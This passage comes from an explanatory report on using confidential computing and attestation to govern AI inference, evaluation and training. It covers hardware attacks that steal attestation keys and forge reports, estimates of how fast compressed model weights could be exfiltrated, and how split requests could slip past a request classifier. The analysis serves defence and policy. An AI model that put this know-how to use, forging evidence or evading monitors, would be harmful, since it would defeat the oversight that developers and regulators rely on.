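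As with NVIDIA's standard check, the policy's author has to add any rule about particular GPUs. In Red Hat's sample token, the processor and the GPU are both rated "affirming", the result needed to release a secret. But both score 0 for "instance identity", outside the range of 2 to 31 that counts as affirming.

A compromise is to require each GPU to be a certain model and have a certificate from the data centre's owner. The owner can then add a replacement by signing a certificate for it, without a change to the broker's policy. The broker has to trust the owner to certify only its own GPUs.

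### Revocation

The broker may need to revoke an approval if someone discovers a firmware flaw, steals a GPU or extracts an attestation key. It can remove a firmware version or guest image from the reference values, block one GPU's identifier, or stop releasing a particular secret.

The manufacturer can also revoke a device's certificate. In Intel's sample evidence, the GPU certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so a GPU's identity effectively lasts until someone revokes it. The certificates for the sample's reference values expire in December 2027 for the driver and October 2027 for the firmware. A verifier therefore needs a source of updated reference values even if the hardware does not change, and NVIDIA's list of responsibilities includes handling their expiry and revocation.

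Revocation affects only later checks. If a broker blocks a GPU at noon, a VM that received its key in the morning can continue until it has to attest again. If the VM attests every 72 minutes, the block might take that long to take effect, and the VM would still hold whatever it had decrypted. The data owner can encrypt future data with a new key, but can't retrieve data that someone has already copied in plaintext.

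Strict revocation can also interrupt legitimate work. If a manufacturer withdraws a widely used firmware version, thousands of GPUs may fail their next check at once. A broker could allow a grace period for minor flaws and immediately block GPUs with serious ones, but the policy has to specify who decides which flaws are serious.

### Rules in Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers' *Policies* describes three sets of rules. The agent policy runs inside the VM and limits the requests the host may make to the guest's management software. The attestation policy defines how Trustee compares evidence with reference values. The resource policy determines which secrets each VM may receive.

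A resource policy can depend on the secret's name as well as the evidence. One of the project's examples releases secrets in a "red" group only to approved AMD VMs and secrets in a "blue" group only to approved Intel VMs. The data owner in the earlier example could put the decryption key in a separate group and require all five conditions before releasing it.

Some of those conditions can go into "init-data", a configuration file that the host supplies when the VM starts. The processor's evidence contains a hash of this file, so the host cannot hide it if it supplies the wrong one. The file could list the permitted GPUs and network peers, and the resource policy could check those entries before the broker releases the key. Many VMs could then use the same guest image with different lists. The image still needs code that reads the lists and enforces them, because the broker cannot observe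 what the VM does after it receives the key.

Confidential Containers' default resource policy is much looser. It accepts evidence from any real confidential VM without checking that its software is approved. The project's stricter examples require an "affirming" result for the processor but do not check the GPU. Anyone who copied one of those examples unchanged could release a secret to a VM whose GPU had failed attestation.

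Red Hat's restricted profile requires both the processor and the GPU to pass attestation. The customer must supply reference values for the processor and guest software, and Red Hat provides a tool to calculate them. NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's measurements without requiring reference values from the customer.

The example policy is not yet practical on Red Hat's version, because each group of containers can have only one confidential GPU, which the host must attach before launch. Software on the host enforces that limit, so a malicious operator could bypass it. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, version 1.12 of Red Hat's software offers confidential GPU support only as a "Technology Preview".

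## Forged evidence and physical attacks

A key broker checks a signed report from a remote machine before sending it a secret. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine processor only if nobody has copied the signing key. Someone with a copy can write any measurement into a report, add the broker's nonce and their own public key, and sign it. The broker then encrypts the secret to that public key, and the forger decrypts it on an ordinary computer.

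A stolen key undermines nearly every rule in the previous sections, because an outside party relies on measured guest software to enforce them. An attacker with the key can forge a report naming an approved image that refuses a ninth GPU, contacts only listed peers and erases its keys on time, even though no such image is running. The attacker's computer can also pose as an approved peer in an attested connection.

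An owner who wants to escape a restriction can attack the hardware more easily than a thief targeting an ordinary cloud, who has to get into someone else's data centre. The owner already has the server, can work on it undisturbed and can buy another if it breaks. Even an AI company that needs no secret from a broker could use forged reports to convince a regulator that its model runs only on approved GPUs.

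### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard. The interposer can record or redirect the encrypted traffic between the processor and memory.

| Attack | Processors and memory | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeons, DDR4 memory | Passive interposer, under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
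| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Active interposer, under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeons, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, DDR5 memory | Passive interposer, under $1,000 | The key behind Intel's TDX and SGX attestation; a signing key from software in an AMD confidential VM |

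SGX, Intel's older technology, protects part of a program rather than a whole VM. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap researchers could build their interposer from second-hand electronics. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to the 2026 essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual. The researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and received a secret that its nodes share.

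WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can build a dictionary of ciphertexts for predictable values and recognise those values when they reappear. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered an Intel key by watching a single signing operation.

The Battering RAM interposer acts like ordinary hardware until someone flips a switch, as the researchers told The Hacker News, and then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, describes the attack as a successor to the team's 2024 BadRAM attack. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware defences, but TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, reports that the new interposer defeats them.

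TEE.fail matters most here because it works against TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 with used parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system to make the relevant data pass through the one memory channel that the interposer monitors. A hostile owner has both the hardware and control of the operating system.

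The stolen key was the processor's Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key for each processor, and the processor uses it to certify the keys that sign TDX and SGX reports. Intel's verification gave the attacked machine its best status, "UpToDate". According to the Ritual essay, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements passed Intel's signature checks with that status. A policy that compares measurements would reject that report, but a forger could just as easily write in the expected values.

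The AMD result was narrower. Zen 5 processors can hide a VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it from the bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. These keys belong to the VM's own software, so an attacker can use them to impersonate that VM but not to sign AMD attestation reports.

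Protecting the attestation key would not be enough either. Secret, a blockchain whose nodes share one master key, runs its contracts inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues read a node's private key from the memory bus and used it to obtain the master key, without the attestation key. A company that loads the same model weights onto a thousand servers has a similar problem, since an attacker needs to compromise only one server.

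### Borrowed GPU evidence

Chuang and colleagues also attacked dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in TDX VMs. After forging the TDX evidence, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack (a host for Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model) passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any hardware protection.

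The researchers used genuine GPU evidence from another machine, so they did not need to break NVIDIA's keys. A guest that checks its session with each GPU would detect this, as the previous section explained, but a forger can skip the check and still claim the measurement of a guest that performs it. An operator could then obtain a key approved for eight listed GPUs and use it on eight others, if it could get the listed GPUs to produce evidence for the broker's nonce.

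TDISP would not solve the problem of forged evidence for an outside verifier, because the evidence that a device belongs to a particular VM still comes from the processor or from software that the processor has measured.

### The manufacturers' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. It had stated this limit in 2021 and did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. Its later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps that position and extends the affected range to fourth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations.

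NVIDIA's exclusion of attackers who probe inside the GPU's package does not cover the dstack attack, which targeted the processor's memory, not the GPU.

The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks from their threat model is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. An outsider would have to get an interposer past guards and biometric locks, and the Ritual essay points out that an insider would probably need help from people who might talk. But if the goal is to restrain the server's owner, the threat model excludes the relevant attacker. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, but a hostile owner controls that protection.

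Intel staff worked on the rented-server system that Patidar and colleagues described in July 2026, nine months after TEE.fail. The system sends encrypted VMs to anonymous hardware owners, and its designers argue that the disk stays confidential even though the provider owns the hardware. They name fifth- and sixth-generation Xeons as suitable, but Intel's notice on TEE.fail lists both. An owner who had extracted a key from such a server could forge the report that unlocks the disk and send it from the registered internet address. The confidentiality claim is therefore hard to reconcile with Intel's notices unless something else keeps owners from tampering.

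Better encryption would remove part of the problem. Intel's optional integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 models, helps against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but it would not stop a passive interposer from recognising repeated ciphertext. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors through a microcode update. Intel's earlier SGX design for client computers avoided deterministic encryption but protected only 512 MB of memory, while the server version supports 1 TB. Memory encryption that is both strong and scalable will therefore require new hardware, and Chuang and colleagues regard it as an open research problem.

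### Attacks that need no interposer

A hostile owner may not need to open the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from a third-generation EPYC (Milan) processor. The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard, which can be done through the server's remote management controller. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with these powers.

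AMD designed its keys so that old, flawed firmware could not forge reports from newer firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed. For the first layer of updatable firmware, version v receives a value derived from

seed(v) = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times.

Newer versions have higher numbers and so involve fewer hashes. Anyone with a newer seed can keep hashing to reach an older one, but cannot reverse the hashes to get from an older seed to a newer one. An attacker who breaks version 5 therefore learns nothing about the seed for version 10, provided the root seed stays hidden.

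Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the root seed but had not properly blocked writes, which let them recover the seed. With it they could forge a report for any firmware version, so a broker gains no protection by requiring the latest firmware. AMD also lets cloud providers install their own attestation keys, but it protects those keys during delivery with the chip's key, so they have the same weakness.

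AMD published a security brief on the first stage in May 2026. A firmware update might block new attacks, but it cannot change a seed that someone has already taken from a chip's fuses. The safest policy is to refuse Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack. Milan predates AMD's support for trusted I/O.

Flaws in Intel's TDX module are easier to repair because the module is software. In a Google and Intel review, Swidowski and colleagues found that a malicious VM could leak the module's memory one bit at a time through speculative execution, in which the processor executes instructions before it knows whether they are needed. One such flaw, CVE-2025-32467, came from an uninitialised variable. The leaks could help an attacker recover cryptographic keys, but the reviewers did not report stealing an attestation key. A broker can require a corrected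 module because the VM's report includes the module's version.

An operator may also be able to corrupt an approved guest without forging evidence. The host gives each VM ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware and contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. In the BadAML attack, which the Ritual essay describes, those programs read and write the VM's private memory. If the launch measurement omits the tables, the attestation report is genuine and identifies the correct image even though the host's code is running inside the guest. The guest image can block such programs, or the broker can require firmware that measures the tables and compare that measurement with an expected value.

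### Proof of a known data centre

A broker could release secrets only to machines in data centres that it trusts to prevent tampering, but the usual attestation reports do not show where a machine is. According to the Ritual essay, nothing in Google's TDX evidence showed that a VM ran at Google, so anyone could boot Google's published firmware at home and produce a similar report. Microsoft and Amazon, however, sign part of the evidence for their own clouds.

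*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records and signs fingerprints of the software a server boots. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres. A verifier then has two signed statements, one traceable to Intel and the other to the provider, and must confirm that both describe the same server.

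In a managed cloud, the provider runs a virtual TPM for each VM. The virtual TPM and the processor both record how the VM booted, and the verifier compares the two records. This check depends on the provider's honesty because the provider runs the virtual TPM.

The second version is for a tenant who rents a whole server and installs a hypervisor that the verifier does not trust:

1. As the server boots, an Intel feature called TXT records the host's software, including the virtual TPM program, in the physical TPM.
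2. The physical TPM unlocks the virtual TPM's signing key only if that record has the expected value.
3. The VM includes a hash of the matching public key in its attestation report.

The design is meant to stop an operator from running a VM on its own premises and forwarding the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues prove that it does under their assumptions, and they built it on Google Cloud servers with TDX. It does not yet work on AMD processors, because SEV-SNP has no registers for measuring software that loads after launch.

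The scheme would keep secrets off a server in someone's garage, where the owner could read them from the memory bus, as in the attack on Secret. But its proof assumes that an attacker cannot forge the processor's signature, and TEE.fail made such forgery possible. An attacker with a stolen Intel key might combine a forged processor report with TPM evidence from a rented cloud server, so the verifier also has to check that the processor belongs to the cloud provider.

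The design also depends on the provider being a disinterested third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by tampering. This is plausible for a cloud company with thousands of customers. But an AI company that runs its own data centre is not disinterested, and its certificate would show only that the server is in a place the company can access.

### Registers of known processors

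Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which a broker accepts only listed processors in places known to be secure. A forged report still has to carry the certificate of the processor whose key the attacker stole. If the attacker bought that processor second-hand and attacked it at home, it would not be on the list, and the broker would reject the report. The list would have stopped strangers from using TEE.fail to join a network, though the owner of a listed server could still have extracted its key and forged reports.

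Intel has designed a standard way to build such a register, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs an identifier that already appears in each processor's reports. The Ritual essay says Intel had not yet released the tools. An alliance that also uses the name Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm who controls each processor. The essay predicts that this will not scale, and the public could not yet search the alliance's register.

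Scale may be less of an obstacle for a regulator that supervises a few large sites. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs contains 25,000 processors if each server has eight GPUs and two processors. Inspectors could record the processors in batches as workers install the servers. Making sure that nobody tampers with them afterwards is harder.

### Seals and inspection

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider strong protection against tampering essential for hardware that enforces rules on AI. They warn that the adversary could be as capable as a state. The section on training jobs discusses this case in connection with treaties.

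A tamper-evident seal shows that someone opened the server, but it does not stop them from fitting an interposer. An enclosure that cut the power and erased secrets when opened could have blocked all three memory-bus attacks, if the owner could not defeat its sensors. Either would complicate maintenance, because memory modules fail and an inspector would have to attend each replacement or reseal the server soon afterwards.

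Inspection without seals would probably have missed these attacks, because an owner could remove the interposer after 15 minutes and continue to use the stolen key. With seals and monthly visits, an inspector should notice a broken seal, but the owner might have had up to a month to send forged reports. Cameras or sensors that report continuously could shorten this period, provided the owner cannot fake their signals.

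The owner could also extract a key before the first seal goes on. Resetting the processor after sealing helps on Intel machines, because a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one. The inspector would then register only the new identifier. None of these measures would reveal the attack on AMD's Milan processors, because that attack leaves the case closed and the seals intact.

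### Revoking a leaked key

Once someone discovers a theft, a broker can block the affected processor, and on Intel machines the owner can reset it and register it again. For a Milan processor, blocking old firmware versions is useless because the root seed produces keys for all of them, so the broker has to block the chip itself.

A stolen key is hard to detect. The processor in TEE.fail still had its "UpToDate" status after the researchers obtained its key, and a forged report can look the same as a real one. A broker might notice if one processor appeared to run more VMs than its server could hold, but a careful forger would keep the numbers plausible. Revocation is therefore most useful against a thief who sells or publishes a key, since other people's use of it may reveal the theft. It is less useful against an owner who forges reports only for its own servers, because a broker has much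 less to notice.

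## Governing inference jobs

Inference means using a trained model to answer requests. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The developer may still want the model to run on someone else's servers if, for instance, a customer insists on its own data centre. The developer can then encrypt the weights and have a key broker release the key only to a VM whose measured software accepts only listed GPUs and contacts only listed peers.

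### What each party wants

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes three parties.

| Party | What it wants | What the others fear from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | To keep the weights and the model's architecture secret | Software that leaks users' data or attacks the host |
| Infrastructure operator | To host the model and show that it cannot read the weights or the data | Copying of the weights or the requests |
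| User | To keep requests and answers secret | Attempts to extract the model, or harmful use of it |

The operator fears the model owner's software because, as NVIDIA points out, a tenant's workload may try to break out of its VM.

Keeping the weights secret and keeping the requests secret are separate choices. An operator can host weights it cannot read and still see every request if users' encryption ends at its gateway. The operator and the user can also be the same company, as when a bank runs a licensed model for its own staff.

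### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a developer licenses a model to such a bank, which has a server with eight GPUs. The steps below follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design and add the device and peer rules from earlier sections.

1. The developer and the bank agree on a guest image. It contains a loader (a general program that decrypts a model and runs it), a list of the eight GPUs and a list of permitted peers. Both companies read the source code, build the image themselves and compare the results. The image contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could take it apart.
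2. The developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second key that never leaves its key service. It sends the encrypted weights and the encrypted key to the bank's ordinary storage.
3. The bank starts the VM and attaches the GPUs. The guest checks each GPU's identity and firmware and refuses any GPU that is not on the list.
4. The guest contacts the key service through a relay program on the host. It sends its attestation evidence, the encrypted key and a temporary public key. If the evidence satisfies the developer's policy, the service decrypts the weights' key and returns it under the temporary key.
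5. The guest fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in private memory and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted link.
6. An employee's program checks the VM's evidence and encrypts a request to a key named in it. The bank's gateway confirms that the employee may use the service and forwards the ciphertext.
7. The guest decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the encrypted answer through the same gateway. It drops packets to any destination that is not on the list.

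If the bank copies the files to a server with other GPUs, the guest rejects those GPUs and does not request the key. Any edit the bank makes to either list changes the measurement, so the key service does not release the key.

The relay in step 4 can also have a list of permitted destinations, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against making that list too broad or letting it go out of date. The bank controls the relay, so the relay's list protects the bank from software that tries to contact the developer without the bank's knowledge. The developer has to rely on the list in the image.

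The developer must also decide where to put the key service. A cloud provider's service is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to write the attestation checks correctly. The service can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it, but this is hard to build because some VM-based designs have no protected storage that survives a restart.

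For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a VM needs to load weights. This leaves an intruder little time to attack the service, but conflicts with the short-lived keys described earlier, which need the service to be always available.

As with flawed firmware, the developer has to remove a flawed image from its policy promptly, or the bank could start the old version and exploit the flaw to read the weights.

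### Designs and working systems

The design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover the security of connections between GPUs, so a developer whose model spans several GPUs has to add protections for NVLink.

NVIDIA's 2026 reference design applies the same idea to proprietary models on customers' servers. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider controls the guest image and the release policy. The customer controls who may send requests, where answers go, and what the system logs. The two sides agree in advance on the permitted network paths, the measurements, and the logging rules.

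NVIDIA doesn't require the bank and the model provider to read each other's source code, although it suggests a review or outside audit for sensitive deployments. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the program that handles the secrets. The difference matters to the bank because NVIDIA says its design does not cover the threat of a malicious guest image from the model provider. Customers can build their own systems from NVIDIA's design, but one way to do so uses Red Hat's support for confidential GPUs, which was still a preview.

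*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. The manifest's public demonstration uses synthetic attestation evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it can show what a policy looks like but not whether the policy holds on a real server.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a consumer service in production, handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. From 2024 it ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced its extension to Google Cloud, on servers with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA says these GPUs are "now used" for the service. Apple said the Google Cloud version would reach its full set of protections gradually during a preview in summer 2026, so some protections may not have been working at launch.

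In Apple's design, the user's device itself restricts where data goes, sending it only to software that Apple has approved. Apple publishes this software for outside researchers to inspect. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, and it can add entries but can't change old ones without being detected. The ledger is a large-scale example of the register of known hardware discussed in the previous section.

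Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data. Someone who had stolen an Intel attestation key would still have to defeat the second vendor's evidence. Apple designed these measures to protect users, and its announcement does not describe a key broker for the weights. The announcement is good evidence that a company can limit a live service to known hardware, but it provides little evidence about keeping a model from an untrusted host.

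### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Safety evaluations create a similar trust problem. If an evaluator sends test questions to a developer's ordinary service, the developer can see them and could train on them, even by accident. If the developer gives the evaluator the model weights, it risks losing control of them. Instead, the evaluator can send the questions and the developer can send the weights to a confidential VM.

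The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which ran on an H100 and an AMD SEV-SNP processor in Microsoft's cloud. Each organisation set up its own server and offered a fake version of its asset, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real one. Both parties reviewed and signed the code. They also approved firewall changes that admitted traffic specifically from the other party, a simple form of peer list.

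The pilot described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. OpenMined acknowledges that the pilot did not protect anyone's actual confidential assets. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins.

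A second pilot did use real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests of a Google model against private prompts. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one H100 with Intel TDX in Google's cloud.

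The design has to cover code as well as data, because Google also wanted to hide parts of the software that runs the model. Hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. The proposed design would let hidden code call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can access the network, so the evaluator can trust the code without reading it.

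The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini's software used proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so some code was neither inspected nor limited to the list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google's own service also checked and signed the attestation evidence. Outsiders could not reproduce the guest operating system builds because they require private signing keys.

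In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the evidence, so an evaluator who distrusts Google cannot fully rely on Isaac and colleagues' claim that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An independent verifier would remove one of these weaknesses. The pilot does show that two organisations will put real secrets into such a system. A regulator would also want to know that the tested model is the one the public uses. Measured software could record a hash of the weights in both the test and the public deployment, so that the two can be compared.

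### How fast weights can leave

A peer list restricts where data can go but not how much of it. An attacker who takes over the guest could send the weights to an approved peer or hide them in answers. A cap on outbound bandwidth slows this down:

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has about one terabyte of weights. Sending them out would take 20 seconds at 400 Gbps, the speed of the card in Microsoft's demonstration, and about nine days at 10 Mbps.

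*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of capping how much data can leave a data centre. If only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The cap also works on encrypted traffic, because enforcing it only requires counting bits. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for defence against the most capable states, calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody detects the attack. The standard also suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.

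*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outbound traffic. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, proposes a stricter facility with fixed software and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks operators could build such a facility with proven technology, but its limited connectivity would rule out most commercial services.

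Text needs little bandwidth. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages a day, or 5,000 words. That is roughly 30 KB. A 10 Mbps connection can carry 108 GB a day, enough for 3.6 million such users if demand were perfectly even and packets had no overhead. If each user also received one 1 MB image a day, it could serve only about 105,000. A 10 Mbps cap is therefore realistic for text but not for a popular image or video service.

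The attacker can shrink the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of 16, by their count, and after some retraining its accuracy on a standard knowledge test had fallen by only 1.6%. Decompression is too slow for everyday use, but a thief needs to do it only once. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink by a factor of 160. They based this estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the restored model.

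But an attacker who wants to stay hidden can't use the whole connection, so the last row of this table assumes that stolen data makes up 1% of the outgoing traffic.

| Outbound rate for the theft | One terabyte | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbps | 20 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| 10 Mbps | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1% of 10 Mbps | 2.5 years | 58 days |

Extra time helps only if someone is looking for the theft. If the defender has a probability p of noticing it each day, and the theft takes T days, Brown and colleagues calculate

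chance of success = (1 − p)^T.

With a 1% chance of detection each day, a theft lasting 2.5 years succeeds about once in 11,000 attempts, while one lasting 58 days succeeds 56% of the time. A defender who set the cap based on uncompressed weights could therefore badly overestimate its protection.

A bandwidth cap does not block a harmful answer, which may be only a page long. It also does not stop a customer from training another model on the answers, or a technician from carrying a drive out of the building. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends letting the server send messages only in reply to requests. This keeps software in the VM from initiating contact with outsiders, but an attacker with customer accounts can send the requests.

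The cap is also poorly suited to the bank's deployment. The encrypted weights are in the bank's storage, outside the VM, so a thief with access to that storage needs only the decryption key. A 256-bit key crosses a 10 Mbps connection in 26 microseconds. The bank also controls the network and could raise the cap. Bandwidth limits are most useful in a developer's own data centre, where every copy of the weights can stay behind the cap. On a customer's servers, the developer must rely mainly on the measured software to protect the key.

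### Whether secrecy hides misuse

Developers and cloud companies often find misuse by reading requests. In the bank's deployment, neither the developer nor the staff who run the bank's servers can see them. NVIDIA's design withholds operational logs from the model provider. Apple promises that its service retains no data from requests and gives nobody privileged access while it runs. If an employee used such a system to plan a cyberattack, an investigator might have no record to examine.

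This objection applies to keeping requests secret, not weights. The developer and the bank could keep step 4, which protects the weights, but decrypt requests at the bank's gateway, where the bank could log them. Even with full encryption, the bank could see at its gateway who sent each request, when, and how large it was. The developer would see less if it gave the bank an ordinary copy of the model, because the bank could also remove any safeguards.

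Supporters of confidential inference reply that the safeguards can be part of the measured image. The developer could include a classifier that checks each request and answer, and the bank could not remove it without losing access to the key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme called "controlled deployment", in which a model would run only on approved devices with the required safeguards, while users kept private access to it. This scheme depends on a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor for each AI chip or group of chips, and nobody has yet built these at scale.

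A monitor can already run inside the protected environment. The prototype in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a second language model, Qwen3-8B, to supervise the main one on a server with TDX and an H100. The monitor comes from a different vendor than the models it supervises. The prototype is meant to protect private data, so it does not show how well such a monitor would catch someone trying to misuse a model.

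Attestation would prove that the approved classifier is running, but not that it works. Suppose an attacker splits the plan for a cyberattack into forty harmless-looking requests and sends them from ten accounts. A classifier that keeps no record of past requests is unlikely to detect the plan, though a developer with a month of logs might connect the requests. The reply is therefore convincing for misuse that is visible in a single conversation, but much weaker for misuse that is visible only as a pattern across conversations.

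Users want to inspect the image to make sure it doesn't leak their data, but an attacker can study the same image to find requests that the classifier misses. The developer could keep the classifier's weights encrypted, as it does with the model's weights, and publish only the code that runs them. Users would then know where the classifier can send data, but not which requests it blocks.

The image could also preserve some evidence, either by keeping encrypted records for thirty days or by sending flagged conversations to one named reviewer on the peer list. Users could read this rule in the code before they sent anything. They would have less privacy, and false alarms would expose innocent conversations, but investigators would have some evidence to examine. For misuse with severe consequences, this seems better than either complete secrecy or complete logging.

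A regulator may need only totals, such as how many requests the classifier blocked, or proof that a particular model passed a test before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that record traces of their activity for confidential analysis, so that an inspector learns whether a company followed a rule without seeing its data. The paper warns that this approach still has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

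As with a paravisor, the regulator would also have to approve the image, or a model owner could leave out the safeguards. Even then, the rule constrains the bank more than the developer, because the developer normally has an unencrypted copy of the weights from training and does not need the key.

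## Governing training jobs

A training run creates the model's weights, so an outside party cannot block it by withholding the key to decrypt them. The developer usually owns the code and data too, so to restrict the run, a regulator needs control over something else the developer cannot do without. Several proposals focus on the chips' ability to work together, because developers train the largest models on thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips) that constantly exchange results over fast links.

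A regulator could cap the size of a training run by limiting how many accelerators can exchange data at full speed. It could instead certify the run by requiring signed evidence of which accelerators took part and what they did. Certification doesn't prevent a developer from breaking a rule, but it should expose the breach.

### What a cluster limit does to a training run

Suppose a rule allows at most 256 accelerators in a group, and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second without interruption. That speed is plausible for a recent chip. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips whose peak speed works out at 2.25 × 10^15 per chip, and real training runs well below the peak. In 30 days the group performs

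256 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 operations.

The table shows how long the same group would need to reach some larger totals.

| Total operations | Significance | Time for one group of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban on larger runs, in an agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 | 45 days |
| 10^25 | Threshold for extra duties in the EU AI Act | 1.2 years |
| 10^26 | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 12 years |
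| 5 × 10^26 | A run five times the California threshold | 62 years |

A developer would need about 64,300 accelerators, or 252 such groups working together, to finish the largest of these runs in 90 days.

The cap limits the speed of a run, not its total size, so a group left running long enough passes any threshold. Better algorithms also shorten the wait, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. Rahman puts the recent improvement in pretraining efficiency at a factor of three per year. If that continued for four years, the same capability would take 81 times fewer operations, and the 62 years would shrink to about nine months.

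### Fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the "fixed set" in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod, where they communicate with each other at full speed but with anything outside only over a deliberately slow connection. A protected component disables the accelerators if it detects altered firmware or added chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar speed limit but leaves the exact speed to later research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests 400 Gb/s inside the pod and 1 Mb/s outside it. Special network equipment would enforce these speeds, with a physical switch whose position an inspector could check.

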